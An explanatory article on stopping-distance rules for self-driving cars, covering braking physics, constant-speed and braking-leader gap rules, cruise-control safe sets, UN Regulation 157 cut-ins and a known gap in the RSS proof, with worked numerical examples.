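# Stopping-distance rules as a safety criterion for self-driving cars

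## What a stopping-distance rule says

A stopping-distance rule requires a vehicle to stay at least as far from whatever is ahead of it as the distance it needs to stop. Human drivers learn such rules as advice. For a self-driving car, engineers can write the rule as a formula, evaluate it many times a second, and treat any shorter gap as unsafe. Anyone can check the formula by hand, which is much of its appeal as a safety criterion. Whether a car that obeys it is safe depends on assumptions about brakes, sensors and other drivers, which are harder to check.

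The *own car* is the self-driving car that has to keep its distance, and the *leader* is the vehicle directly ahead in the same lane. The *gap*, d, is the distance from the front of the own car to the rear of the leader, or to an obstacle. In the running example, the own car drives at 30 m/s (108 km/h, or 67 mph) and brakes at 6 m/s², slowing by 6 m/s each second.

### Braking distance and stopping distance

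Suppose the own car brakes at a steady rate a from a speed v. After t seconds its speed is v − at, so it stands still after v/a seconds, which in the example is 5 seconds. The speed falls along a straight line, so its average over the whole stop is half the starting speed. Average speed times duration gives the *braking distance*:

(v/2) × (v/a) = v²/2a

A car that brakes steadily from 30 m/s to a stop in 5 seconds averages 15 m/s and travels 75 m. From 15 m/s, the car takes half as long to stop and averages half the speed, so it travels 18.75 m. Doubling the speed therefore quadruples the braking distance. An energy balance gives the same result, because the brakes have to remove the kinetic energy ½mv² by applying a force ma over the braking distance, and the mass m cancels. Liikenneturva, Finland's road safety organisation, says in *Safe distance* that driving a quarter slower halves the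 braking distance, though the calculated reduction is about 44%.

Even a small shortfall in distance matters, because the car loses most of its speed in the second half of the 75 m it needs to stop. At the halfway point it is still doing 21 m/s. If the obstacle is 70 m away, the car hits it at nearly 8 m/s (28 km/h).

No car brakes at the instant something happens. Sensors have to register the event, software has to interpret it, and the brakes have to build up pressure. The *response time*, ρ, runs from the event ahead until the own car starts to brake, and in that time the car covers ρv at full speed. With ρ = 0.5 s this adds 15 m, and the total is the *stopping distance*:

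ρv + v²/2a = 15 m + 75 m = 90 m

The values people use in this formula vary considerably. Britain's official road rulebook has printed typical stopping distances since 1946, and The AA's *Drivers overestimate stopping distances* (2026), a survey by the British motoring organisation, notes that the figures have not changed since the editions of 1959 and 1965. At 70 mph they are 21 m of thinking and 75 m of braking, which implies a response time of 0.67 s and a deceleration of about 6.5 m/s². SWOV's *Headway times and road safety* (2012), a fact sheet from the Dutch road safety research institute, assumes a one-second response and 5 m/s² on a wet road, which gives a stopping distance of more than 140 m from 120 km/h. *Hermes Seal* (2026), which describes a way for a car to prove cryptographically that it is keeping a safe distance without revealing its speed or position, uses the example of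 a car approaching a stop sign at 30 mph (13.41 m/s). The car travels 13.41 m during a one-second response and 12.22 m while braking, about 25.6 m in total. That implies braking at roughly 7.4 m/s²; at SWOV's 5 m/s², the braking distance would be 18 m. All three sources use the same physics, which gives no reason to prefer one set of values.

### Gap, time gap and time to collision

A car's stopping distance depends only on its own speed, brakes and response. The rule compares this distance with the gap, or following distance, which is the actual spacing on the road. Two other measures are easy to confuse with these because both are measured in seconds.

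Suppose the own car drives at 30 m/s, 60 m behind a leader driving at 25 m/s. The *time gap* is the gap divided by the own car's speed, here 2 seconds. The *closing speed*, v − v_L, is the own car's speed minus the leader's, here 5 m/s. The *time to collision* is the time until contact if both cars hold their present speeds. It equals the gap divided by the closing speed, here 12 seconds.

If the leader drives at 30 m/s instead, the time gap is still 2 seconds and the stopping distance is still 90 m, but the cars no longer approach each other, so the time to collision is infinite. This gives little assurance of safety. If the leader brakes at 8 m/s² and the following car keeps its speed, the time to collision is under 3 seconds after only 2 seconds of braking.

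### Three versions of the rule

How large a gap the own car needs depends on what the thing ahead might do. There are three standard assumptions:

- *Standing obstacle:* it does not move, and the own car needs its full stopping distance, ρv + v²/2a.
- *Constant-speed rule:* the leader keeps its present speed, and the own car only has to shed the closing speed, which takes (v − v_L)²/2a plus any margin.
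- *Braking-leader rule:* the leader may brake to a stop at any moment, at a rate of at most a_L, and its braking distance counts in the own car's favour: ρv + v²/2a − v_L²/2a_L.

With both cars at 30 m/s and a_L = 8 m/s², the required gaps are 90 m, nothing beyond the margin, and about 34 m. The same gap can therefore be far too short or safe, depending on what the rule assumes about the other car's behaviour. The best-known braking-leader rule is the first rule of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a formal model of safe driving that Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017).

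The two-second rule from driving lessons belongs to the braking-leader family. If both cars have the same speed and the same brakes, their braking distances cancel, leaving a following distance of ρv, which is a fixed time gap. *A unified dynamical modeling framework for cruise control and adaptive cruise control* (2026) makes this reduction explicitly and adds a minimum spacing for cars at a standstill. SWOV likewise explains that the two seconds cover drivers' reaction times, which range from under one second to about two, and that the rule works because passenger cars brake at similar rates.

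SWOV also stresses that a two-second gap is far too short for a complete emergency stop. At 30 m/s the gap is 60 m, but the stopping distance is 90 m. If the vehicle ahead stops dead, for example by hitting a stationary lorry, the following car hits it at 19 m/s.

According to FetchYourNews' *National Safety Council recommends the 3-Second Rule* (2022), the American safety organisation first advised drivers to leave one car length for every 10 mph. It switched to a two-second gap in the 1970s because drivers found it easier to apply, then to three seconds in the 1990s. For a car 4.5 m long, the car-length rule also gives a constant time gap, of about one second at any speed.

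### The formula as a speed limit

Often the distance is fixed and the speed is what the car can choose. Solving v²/2a = d for v gives

v = √(2ad)

which is the highest speed from which the car can brake to a stop within d. For 75 m at 6 m/s² it is 30 m/s. If fog cuts the view to 37.5 m it is 21 m/s, so losing half the view costs less than a third of the speed. These figures leave out the response time. With ρ = 0.5 s the limit for 75 m falls to about 27 m/s, from v = √(a²ρ² + 2ad) − aρ.

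This kind of speed limit was law long before self-driving cars existed. By the late 1920s, American courts were using the phrase *assured clear distance ahead* for the stretch of road that a driver can count on being free and must be able to stop within. The *Speed limits* section of the Ohio Revised Code still forbids driving too fast to stop within that distance. A prosecutor need not state the defendant's speed, since the offence depends on the relation between speed and clear road. The 1968 United Nations Convention on Road Traffic requires a driver to be able to stop "within his range of forward vision and short of any foreseeable obstruction".

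The convention separately, and more vaguely, requires drivers following another vehicle to keep enough distance to avoid a collision if it suddenly slows or stops. National laws tend to be just as vague. CEDR's *Distance between vehicles*, a survey by Europe's national road directors, found that Estonia and Finland require enough room in case the car ahead brakes or stops, and treat two seconds only as a rule of thumb. Rule 126 in The Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders*, the British rulebook, contains both standards. It says the safe rule is never to get closer than the overall stopping distance, and then recommends a gap of at least two seconds on high-speed roads. At 70 mph, the overall stopping distance is 96 m and a two-second gap is about 63 m. The stopping distance is enough even if the vehicle in front stops instantly, while the two-second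 gap relies on that vehicle taking some distance to stop.

A self-driving car can use the formula in several places, including the planner, the software that chooses path and speed for the next few seconds. *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options* (2025) turns a braking-leader criterion into upper and lower bounds on the acceleration that a learned driving policy may command. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) trains a highway policy using a safe distance that assumes the leader brakes at maximum. Automatic emergency braking, which steps in when a crash is close, can use a third arrangement of the formula, a = v²/2d, which gives the deceleration needed to stop within distance d. For a car at 30 m/s with an obstacle 50 m ahead, this is 9 m/s², more than the example car can deliver, so it is already too late to stop in time.

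The last place is a *guard*, a simple program that checks the main driving software's commands and overrides them if necessary. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that uses √(2ad) almost literally. For a red light, d is the distance to the stop line minus a buffer. The guard computes the highest speed from which the car can still stop in that distance, and brakes or cuts the throttle if the car is going faster.

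### The safety argument

Put as an argument, the case for a stopping-distance rule has six premises.

1. The leader or obstacle moves no worse than the rule allows for: it stands still, keeps its speed, or brakes at no more than a_L.
2. Once the own car brakes, it decelerates at a or more until it stands still.
3. It starts to brake within ρ of the event ahead, and does not speed up in the meantime.
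4. Its sensors have detected the object and measured the gap and the speeds correctly.
5. Only the vehicle or obstacle ahead matters, and the gap was safe to begin with.
6. The assumed limits a_L, a and ρ are reasonable.

Conclusion: the own car does not collide with what is ahead.

The conclusion follows from the premises. If the obstacle is standing still, the gap starts out at least as long as the stopping distance (premise 5). As the car approaches, there is therefore a last moment at which the two are equal, and the car correctly identifies that moment from its measurements (premise 4). From then on, it travels at most ρv before braking (premise 3) and at most v²/2a afterwards (premise 2). These distances add up to no more than the gap, and the obstacle has not come any closer (premise 1).

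When the car ahead is moving, the required gap is the following car's stopping distance minus the distance the car ahead is sure to cover. A proof that this gap is safe must also show that the cars do not touch partway through the stop. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove this for the case where the car ahead brakes harder than the car behind it. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the RSS distance rule, with the cars' motion written as differential equations, so the conclusion can be wrong only if a premise is wrong.

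The formula is no help there, because it takes every premise as given. Put the example car 90 m from a standing obstacle, exactly its stopping distance, and make one premise false at a time:

| Change | Speed on reaching the obstacle |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Braking is 5 m/s², not 6 (premise 2) | 12.2 m/s (44 km/h) |
| Response takes 1 s, not 0.5 s (premise 3) | 13.4 m/s (48 km/h) |
| The true gap is 81 m, not 90 m (premise 4) | 10.4 m/s (37 km/h) |

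The computer calculates correctly in every row and finds a safe gap each time, but the premises need separate evidence from brake tests, road-surface measurements, sensor trials and records of how people drive. A working system also has to account for driving conditions. *VLM-CASE* (2026), for example, ties the self-driving car's braking to the reported grip of the road and adds a margin to the gap that grows as visibility worsens. The guarantee that Patiño Idarraga and colleagues give for their guard holds only if perception reports the hazard correctly, which is premise 4. Premise 5 fails whenever another vehicle moves into the gap from the next lane, whatever the values of a and ρ.

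Premise 6 concerns whether the limits are reasonable, and the first five premises are enough to rule out a collision without it. But a designer can make premise 1 nearly certain by assuming that the leader might stop instantly, and the car will then need 90 m behind every vehicle on the motorway. If the designer assumes gentler braking, traffic can flow, but some driver will eventually brake harder than assumed and make premise 1 false. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and argue that regulation should set the values.

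## If the car ahead keeps its speed

Under the constant-speed rule, the self-driving car only has to slow to the speed of the car ahead before the gap closes, rather than stop.

### Losing the closing speed

To a passenger looking out of the leader's back window, the leader seems to stand still and the own car approaches at the closing speed. If the own car brakes at a, the closing speed falls by a every second. This is the standing-obstacle problem again with a lower starting speed, so before the two speeds match the gap shrinks by

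(v − v_L)²/2a

Measuring speeds relative to the road gives the same answer. Suppose the following car drives at 30 m/s and the car ahead keeps a speed of 20 m/s. Braking at 6 m/s², the following car takes 1.67 seconds to slow to 20 m/s and travels 41.7 m in that time. The car ahead travels 33.3 m, so the gap shrinks by 8.3 m, which is 10²/12.

The back-window view gives the right answer only while the leader's speed is steady. If the leader brakes, the passenger slows down with it, and the closing speed falls by only a − a_L each second. With a = 6 m/s² and a_L = 8 m/s², that difference is negative, so the closing speed grows by 2 m/s each second even though the following car is braking fully.

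During the response time the gap shrinks at the closing speed, which adds ρ(v − v_L) to the required gap. With ρ = 0.5 s and a closing speed of 10 m/s, this term is 5 m and the total is 13.3 m. Many versions of the rule leave this term out and add a fixed margin or a time gap instead.

The assumption is safest for an obstacle at rest, since a parked car cannot slow down any further.

### A safe set for cruise control

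In 2014 Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada, in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control*, turned the constant-speed rule into a condition that a controller can enforce. Adaptive cruise control holds a speed chosen by the driver and slows down behind slower traffic. In their model the leader drives at a constant speed, and the controller has to meet three demands:

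- reach the chosen speed, 24 m/s, when the road allows it;
- stay at least "half the speedometer" behind the leader;
- never brake or accelerate harder than 0.3 g, where g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 m/s².

The "half the speedometer" rule sets the minimum gap in metres at half the speed in km/h. With speed in m/s, this is d ≥ 1.8v, a time gap of 1.8 seconds. The limit of 0.3 g, or 2.94 m/s², is for comfort. It is about half the 6 m/s² of the running example and far below what brakes can do in an emergency.

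The second and third demands can conflict. Suppose the own car, at 24 m/s, comes up behind a leader doing 13.89 m/s (50 km/h) and starts to brake only when the time gap has shrunk to 1.8 s. The gap is shrinking by 10.1 m every second. Each 1 m/s that the own car loses reduces the gap it needs by 1.8 m, so to keep up it would have to brake at 10.1/1.8 = 5.6 m/s², nearly twice the comfort limit. It therefore has to start earlier. Ames and colleagues work out how much earlier as follows:

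1. Ignore air and rolling resistance. Both help the car to slow down, so leaving them out is cautious.
2. Under the hardest permitted braking, the speed after t seconds is v − 0.3g × t.
3. This equals the leader's speed after (v − v_L)/0.3g seconds.
4. Over that time the gap shrinks by (v − v_L)²/(2 × 0.3g).
5. The gap that remains must still be at least 1.8v.

Together, the steps give the condition

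d − (v − v_L)²/(2 × 0.3g) ≥ 1.8v

The *safe set* is all combinations of gap and speed that satisfy this condition. From any of these, the car can match the leader's speed and keep its 1.8-second headway without braking harder than 0.3 g.

Ames and colleagues simulate a car that starts at 20 m/s, 100 m behind a leader at 13.89 m/s. The closing speed is 6.11 m/s, so the gap shrinks by 6.3 m while the car slows to the leader's speed. The time gap adds 36 m, for a required gap of about 42 m. If the car speeds up to 24 m/s, the required gap rises to about 61 m. The first run left out the controller's braking term and comfort limit. The car kept the half-speedometer distance but exceeded 0.3 g, both when speeding up and when braking. With both added, it stayed within every limit, braked earlier and kept further back.

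The condition is stricter than it needs to be. Step 5 requires a gap of 1.8 seconds at the speed the car had before braking, although the car has slowed to the leader's speed by the end of braking. For the starting speeds in the simulation, a gap of 36.1 m would be enough to keep the time gap at 1.8 seconds throughout the braking. The extra 6 m or so is a safety margin, but it comes from the closing-speed term and disappears when both cars drive at the same speed, leaving only the time gap.

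Control researchers have kept this test problem almost unchanged. *Safety Embedded Adaptive Control Using Barrier States* (2025) uses a leader at a constant 14 m/s, a chosen speed of 24 m/s and the requirement d ≥ 1.8v, and examines what happens when the controller does not know the car's rolling resistance. In *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026), Kiss, Daş and colleagues also use a leader at 14 m/s and a time gap of 1.8 s, with a braking limit of 1.96 m/s² and 3 m of extra distance. Their rule requires about 48 m at 20 m/s.

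Kiss and colleagues then add a delay of 1.2 seconds between the command to brake and the braking itself. A controller designed without accounting for the delay broke both the distance rule and the braking limit, even though the leader never changed its speed. At a closing speed of 6 m/s, the gap shrinks by 7.2 m before the brakes begin to work. The rule can therefore fail behind a leader that keeps its speed if the controller wrongly assumes that its own car brakes at once. Kiss and colleagues also write that the squared term "encodes the physically correct stopping distance", which is true for an obstacle at rest. For a moving leader, the term gives the distance needed to match its speed, and the car may still have to stop after that.

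### Why designers accept the assumption

The rule needs only the gap and the two speeds, which the self-driving car measures, and that car's own braking rate. The car does not need to know how well the leader can brake or whether the leader is braking now. Molnar, Orosz and Ames (2023), in *On the Safety of Connected Cruise Control*, point out that range sensors have difficulty measuring the leader's acceleration. Their design receives the acceleration by radio from the leader, which works only if the leader has a transmitter.

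The formula is also short enough for an engineer to differentiate by hand, which helps when a controller has to enforce it continuously. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016), the follow-up to the 2014 work, allows for the lead car braking up to a fixed limit, and even its simpler formula has four cases.

The rule is correct whenever the car ahead does not slow down. If that car speeds up, it covers more road than the formula assumes, so the gap is always longer than predicted.

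Catching up with steady traffic is the typical case. A car doing 30 m/s behind a lorry doing 25 m/s has to slow by only 5 m/s. While it brakes, the gap shrinks by 2.1 m at 6 m/s², or 4.2 m at the gentler 0.3 g, a small fraction of the 90 m stopping distance. The constant-speed rule is therefore the sensible choice for planning a smooth approach. It causes difficulties when it is also used as the safety criterion, which has to cover the few seconds in which the vehicle ahead does brake.

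### When the leader brakes after all

Both cars in the running example now drive at 30 m/s with a gap of 10 m. The closing speed is zero, so the gap counts as safe under the bare rule, which has no margin or time gap. The leader then brakes at 8 m/s², and the car behind responds after 0.5 s by braking at 6 m/s².

The last column of the table shows the margin by which the self-driving car satisfies the rule, h = d − (v − v_L)²/2a. The situation is safe under the rule if h is positive.

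| Time | Own car | Leader | Gap | Closing speed | Margin h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 30 m/s | 30 m/s | 10.0 m | 0 m/s | 10.0 m |
| 0.5 s | 30 m/s | 26 m/s | 9.0 m | 4 m/s | 7.7 m |
| 1.0 s | 27 m/s | 22 m/s | 6.8 m | 5 m/s | 4.7 m |
| 1.5 s | 24 m/s | 18 m/s | 4.0 m | 6 m/s | 1.0 m |
| 2.0 s | 21 m/s | 14 m/s | 0.8 m | 7 m/s | −3.3 m |

The cars collide after 2.1 seconds at a closing speed of 7.2 m/s (26 km/h). The margin turns negative only after 1.6 seconds, when the following car has already been braking at full force for more than a second. Once the leader began to brake, braking alone could not have prevented the collision, because the following car needed about 34 m and had 10 m.

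No designer would choose a gap of ten metres at 30 m/s, which is a third of a second. But the same error occurs at longer gaps and when the cars' speeds differ. The next table compares the gap under the constant-speed rule with the gap the own car needs if the leader brakes to a stop at 8 m/s². The own car travels at 30 m/s, the leader's speed varies, and both columns leave out the response time.

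| Leader's speed | Constant-speed rule | Needed if the leader brakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 75 m | 75 m |
| 10 m/s | 33 m | 69 m |
| 20 m/s | 8 m | 50 m |
| 30 m/s | 0 m | 19 m |

The shortfall is greatest near the middle of the range, reaching about 43 m when the leader is doing 17 m/s. A stopped leader cannot slow down further, and one at 30 m/s needs 56 m to stop, which gives the own car room to brake. A leader at 17 m/s can stop within 18 m, while the own car needs 75 m. The constant-speed rule is therefore least accurate when a fast car is closing in on a much slower one, even though it seems designed for that situation.

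### Does constant rechecking help?

A defender of the rule can reply that the car's software keeps recomputing the required gap, perhaps fifty times a second. When the leader slows down, the measured v_L drops, the required gap grows and the following car brakes. On this view, the assumption has to hold only for the fiftieth of a second between checks, and any leader's speed barely changes in that time.

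The reply would succeed if braking could always restore the margin, or at least preserve it. Whether it can follows from the rate at which h changes while both cars brake, the own car at a and the leader at a_L:

- The gap d shrinks at the closing speed, v − v_L.
- The closing speed itself changes by a_L − a each second.
- The term (v − v_L)²/2a therefore changes at (v − v_L)(a_L − a)/a.

Subtracting the change in the squared term from the change in the gap gives

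rate of change of h = −(v − v_L) − (v − v_L)(a_L − a)/a = −(v − v_L) × a_L/a

If the car ahead keeps its speed, a_L is zero and full braking holds the margin constant, as the rule is meant to ensure. If the car ahead brakes at all, the margin falls even under full braking. In the running example it falls by 5.3 m per second when the following car starts to brake, and by 8 m per second one second later. Frequent checks detect the loss promptly, but the following car cannot stop it because it is already braking as hard as the formula allows. To hold the margin steady, it would have to brake at a + a_L, which is 14 m/s² in this example and more than ordinary tyres can deliver even on a dry road.

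Even if the car rechecks perfectly and brakes at its full 6 m/s² the instant the leader brakes, the closing speed grows by 2 m/s every second, and the cars collide after 3.2 seconds at 6.3 m/s, when the 10 m gap is used up. The half-second response added less than 1 m/s to the impact speed. A car that follows the rule literally does worse than in either of these cases, because it brakes only when the margin reaches zero. That happens after 1.04 seconds, and the car then hits the leader at 9.6 m/s.

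Rechecking works if the car keeps some braking in reserve. Suppose the formula uses 0.3 g and the brakes can manage 6 m/s². The car can then hold its margin behind a leader that brakes at up to about 3 m/s², provided the software is allowed to exceed the comfort limit. The 2014 controller by Ames and colleagues can't exceed that limit because it treats it as a fixed constraint.

Molnar and colleagues found the same dependence with a related criterion, which requires the gap to be at least a small fixed distance plus a set number of seconds times the closing speed. At equal speeds, this requires only the fixed distance, 1 m in their examples, whereas a time gap of 1.67 s would require 26 m for a car at 15 m/s. Their cruise controller could guarantee the closing-speed criterion only by responding to the leader's acceleration as well. At the edge of the safe set, the following car has to brake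 at least as hard as the leader, and harder if it is closing in. This is always possible in their model, which sets no limit on the following car's braking, but not in the running example, where the following car can brake at only 6 m/s² and the leader at 8 m/s².

### What a time gap adds

The 2014 safe set requires a gap of at least 1.8 seconds, so a car at 30 m/s must stay at least 54 m behind a leader at the same speed. This rules out the 10 m example. Whether 54 m is enough depends on how hard the following car then brakes.

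Let both cars drive at the same speed v, with a gap of exactly 1.8v. The leader brakes to a stop at 8 m/s², and the own car brakes at 0.3 g without any delay. The own car needs the difference between the two braking distances:

v²/5.89 − v²/16 ≈ 0.107v²

The gap is long enough if 1.8v is at least 0.107v², which holds up to about 17 m/s (60 km/h). Above that speed the gap is too short, because it grows in proportion to speed while the difference in braking distances grows with the square of speed. At 20 m/s the car has 36 m and needs 43 m. At 30 m/s it has 54 m and needs 97 m, and it hits the stationary leader at nearly 16 m/s (57 km/h).

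Most of that failure is due to the comfort limit. If the following car may brake at its full 6 m/s², it needs a gap of only 34 m at 30 m/s, response time included, so the 54 m gap is ample. Even at 0.3 g, it can avoid hitting a leader that brakes to a stop from that speed at up to about 4.5 m/s². A cruise controller with a 1.8-second gap can therefore be quite safe on a motorway if a separate emergency system takes over when the leader brakes hard. The protection comes from the time gap, since the closing-speed term is zero when the leader starts to brake.

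Another way to relax the assumption is to treat the leader's behaviour as random. In *Distribution-Free Probabilistic Environmental Control Barrier Functions with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (2026), the leader's acceleration varies from one time step to the next, and the method uses a sample of accelerations to calibrate how much variation the controller must allow for. This is more realistic than a constant speed, but the method treats the accelerations as independent draws from a single distribution, which does not fit hard braking. A stop from 30 m/s at 8 m/s² lasts 3.75 seconds, which at ten steps per second means 37 extreme values in a row. That would practically never happen if the draws were independent.

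### The rule in a regulation

The constant-speed rule also has legal force. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the conditions for approving automated lane keeping systems, which steer a car within its lane and control its speed without help from the driver. One paragraph deals with a vehicle that moves into the lane just ahead. The system has to avoid a collision if the time to collision at that moment is greater than

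v_rel/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v_rel is the closing speed. "That moment" has a precise definition: the outside of the intruding front tyre crosses a line 0.3 m inside the own car's lane, measured from the outer edge of the lane marking. Multiplying the threshold by the closing speed turns it into a distance:

(v − v_L)²/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s × (v − v_L)

With braking at 6 m/s² and a response time of 0.35 s, the constant-speed rule gives a threshold time to collision of 1.18 s at a closing speed of 10 m/s. That is a distance of 11.8 m, with 8.3 m for braking and 3.5 m for the response. At 22 m/s (80 km/h), the threshold is 2.2 s, or about 49 m.

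*UN Regulation No 157* explicitly requires the system to avoid a collision if the vehicle cutting in "maintains its longitudinal speed", which must be lower than the self-driving car's, and if its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 s beforehand. Both conditions were already in the original text, published in the Official Journal of the European Union in 2021, when the regulation limited such systems to 60 km/h. The limit is now 130 km/h, so much higher closing speeds are possible.

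The threshold determines which collisions the system must be able to avoid, but it would make a poor following distance. Suppose a car doing 20 m/s cuts in 11.8 m ahead of a self-driving car doing 30 m/s and immediately brakes at 8 m/s². If the self-driving car has a response time of 0.35 s and brakes at 6 m/s², it hits the other car after 0.94 s, at a closing speed of 14 m/s (50 km/h). The paragraph on cut-ins does not cover this collision, because the other car did not keep its speed. The regulation does require a system to avoid hitting a leader that brakes as hard as it can, but not if that leader has just cut in and left less than the minimum following distance. In that case, the system has only a general duty to minimise the risk.

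Alms, Couéraud and Wagner (2024), in *Perspectives on an ALKS model in SUMO*, simulated the cut-in paragraph as a driver model. In every run the vehicle cutting in kept its speed, so the assumption about the leader was true. They varied both cars' speeds, the distance between them and how fast the other car moved sideways. The regulation's model collided in 15% of the runs at speeds up to 60 km/h and in 21% of those between 70 and 130 km/h. In the same cases, a model based on RSS collided less than half as often, in 5% and 10% of the runs. These rates depend on the choice of test cases, many of them extreme, and are a poor guide to how often crashes would happen on the road. Alms and colleagues conclude that in some situations even a simple real system could outperform the regulation's requirement, and they could not tell whether its drafters intended this.

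## If the car ahead brakes hard

The braking-leader rule covers hard braking by the car ahead, which the constant-speed rule leaves out. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues offer a proof that a car obeying the RSS version of the rule never runs into the car ahead, as long as that car stays within the assumed limits. The proof also relies on an assumption about the two cars' brakes that the rule does not state.

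### The RSS distance

RSS calls a gap safe, for a given response time ρ, if the own car avoids a collision in every case that stays within three limits:

- the leader brakes at a_L or less;
- during the response time, the own car accelerates at no more than a set rate, here written a_acc;
- after the response time, the own car brakes at a or more until it stands still.

This definition covers endlessly many cases, but one of them is the worst. A leader that brakes harder is further back at every later moment. An own car that accelerates more, or brakes less, is further forward. The worst case therefore has all three quantities at their limits, and a gap that is long enough for it is long enough for all the others. Comparing the points where the two cars come to rest in that case gives the required gap:

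ρv + ½a_acc ρ² + (v + ρa_acc)²/2a − v_L²/2a_L

This is the braking-leader rule, adjusted for a following car that is speeding up when the leader brakes, as a car on cruise control might be when closing up to traffic. The second term is the extra distance the following car covers during the response time because it is accelerating, and the third is its braking distance from the higher speed it has reached. If the sum is negative, the required gap is zero.

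In the running example, with both cars at 30 m/s, the car behind needs a gap of 33.75 m if it does not accelerate during the response time. If it may accelerate at 2 m/s² during that time, it can reach 31 m/s before braking, and the required gap rises to 39.1 m. Almost all of the extra 5.3 m comes from braking from 31 m/s instead of 30. If the car behind keeps a gap of only 33.75 m and is accelerating at 2 m/s² when the car ahead brakes, it hits the car ahead at 8 m/s (29 km/h).

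If the leader drives at 20 m/s and everything else stays the same, again without acceleration, the leader needs only 25 m to stop. The required gap is then 15 + 75 − 25 = 65 m. The constant-speed rule gives 8.3 m for the same two cars, or 13.3 m with the response time.

RSS allows a to be less than the car's full braking power. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, an introduction to the logic behind the model, treats it as the hardest braking that is still comfortable, so that the car doesn't need to make an emergency stop when the car ahead brakes in panic. Gentler braking requires a longer gap. With one set of values he quotes (ρ = 0.3 s, a_acc = 2 m/s², a = 4 m/s², a_L = 8 m/s²), the minimum gap is 70 m when both cars are travelling at 30 m/s.

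### Why the stopping points are enough

The formula compares only where the cars end up, so the proof has to rule out a collision on the way. Here is the running example with the gap at exactly 33.75 m and the leader braking at time zero:

| Time | Own car | Leader | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 30 m/s | 30 m/s | 33.75 m |
| 0.5 s | 30 m/s | 26 m/s | 32.75 m |
| 2.0 s | 21 m/s | 14 m/s | 24.5 m |
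| 3.75 s | 10.5 m/s | 0 m/s | 9.2 m |
| 5.5 s | 0 m/s | 0 m/s | 0 m |

The gap shrinks throughout and is smallest at the end, because the leader loses 8 m/s every second and the self-driving car only 6. If their speeds are ever equal, the leader is slower from then on, and the gap shrinks until both cars have stopped.

Hasuo plots the two cars' speeds over time and distinguishes four cases. In one, the rear car is faster throughout, and the gap is smallest at the end. In two others, the rear car is slower at first and faster later, so the gap grows and then shrinks, and is smallest at the start or the end. In the last, the rear car is slower throughout, and the gap is smallest at the start. In every case, it is enough to check that the cars are apart at the start and when both have stopped. The first condition obviously holds, and the formula ensures the second.

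### Responding to an unsafe gap

A safe gap only describes what the following car could still do. To turn it into a guarantee, RSS prescribes what that car must do when the gap becomes too short, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call the *proper response*. For the first ρ seconds, the car may do anything except accelerate harder than a_acc. It must then brake with a deceleration of at least a until the gap is safe again. If it stops before then, it must stay stopped until the gap is safe. Mobileye's website summarizes this as braking until a safe distance is restored or the car stops, whichever comes first.

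A car that always responds in this way never hits its leader from behind, and the argument is an induction over time:

1. When the car first starts to drive, the gap is safe, because the response forbids starting otherwise. The car has not hit anything before that.
2. Suppose the gap is safe at some later moment. If it stays safe for ever, there is no collision, since the gap has to become unsafe before the cars can touch.
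3. Otherwise there is a first moment at which it becomes unsafe. The gap was safe until just then, so by the definition of a safe gap the prescribed response still avoids a collision, whatever the leader does within its limits.
4. The response ends either when the gap is safe again or when the car has stopped. In the first case the argument returns to step 2. In the second, the car waits until the gap is safe before it drives off, which also leads back to step 2.

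The argument still holds if the leader brakes, lets go, speeds up and brakes again, because it can be restarted from any safe moment. Constant rechecking failed under the constant-speed rule, but it works here because the required gap already includes the distance that would be lost if both cars braked fully, so the alarm comes while braking can still prevent the collision.

The rule places duties only on the car behind, and the proof depends on this. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a variant in which the car in front must also speed up a little when another car approaches fast from behind. A car in the middle of a queue could then have to accelerate for the car behind it and brake for the one in front at the same time. Without this added duty, the software can calculate an acceleration limit for each other vehicle separately and obey the lowest.

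### When the own car has the better brakes

The proof relies on the car ahead braking harder than the car behind. In the 2017 paper, this condition appears only as an inequality in the middle of the proof, not in the definition of a safe gap or the statement of the formula. Hasuo states it explicitly and calls it "crucial", and *Slow Down, Move Over* lists it among the preconditions of its machine-checked proof.

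Without the condition, the formula can be wrong. Suppose the car behind is travelling at 30 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s², while the car ahead is travelling at 20 m/s and can brake at only 4 m/s², like a heavily loaded lorry. With no response time and no acceleration before braking, the car behind needs 56.25 m to stop and the car ahead needs 50 m, so the formula gives a required gap of 6.25 m.

Now put the cars 8 m apart, which the formula counts as safe, and let both brake:

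| Time | Own car | Leader | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 30 m/s | 20 m/s | 8 m |
| 1 s | 22 m/s | 16 m/s | 0 m |
| 2.5 s | 10 m/s | 10 m/s | −4.5 m |
| 5 s | 0 m/s | 0 m/s | 1.75 m |

The cars collide after one second, at a closing speed of 6 m/s. If the calculation ignores the collision, the following car overlaps the leader by up to 4.5 m, falls behind again because it brakes harder, and stops 1.75 m behind it. The stopping-distance formula uses only this final gap, so it doesn't detect the collision.

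Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found this error while checking RSS in a joint project of the safety company Edge Case Research and Intel, which then owned Mobileye. Their correction follows the gap through the braking:

1. During the response time the gap shrinks by (v − v_L)ρ + ½(a_acc + a_L)ρ².
2. By then the closing speed has grown to w = v − v_L + (a_acc + a_L)ρ.
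3. From then on both cars brake, and the closing speed falls by a − a_L every second. It reaches zero after w/(a − a_L) seconds, and at that moment the gap is at its smallest.
4. In that time the gap shrinks by a further w²/2(a − a_L).

If the following car has better brakes than the car ahead and is still faster when it starts to brake, the required gap is the sum of the losses in steps 1 and 4 or the original RSS distance, whichever is longer. In the example, the loss is zero in step 1 and 10²/(2 × 4) = 12.5 m in step 4, so the required gap is 12.5 m, twice the original figure.

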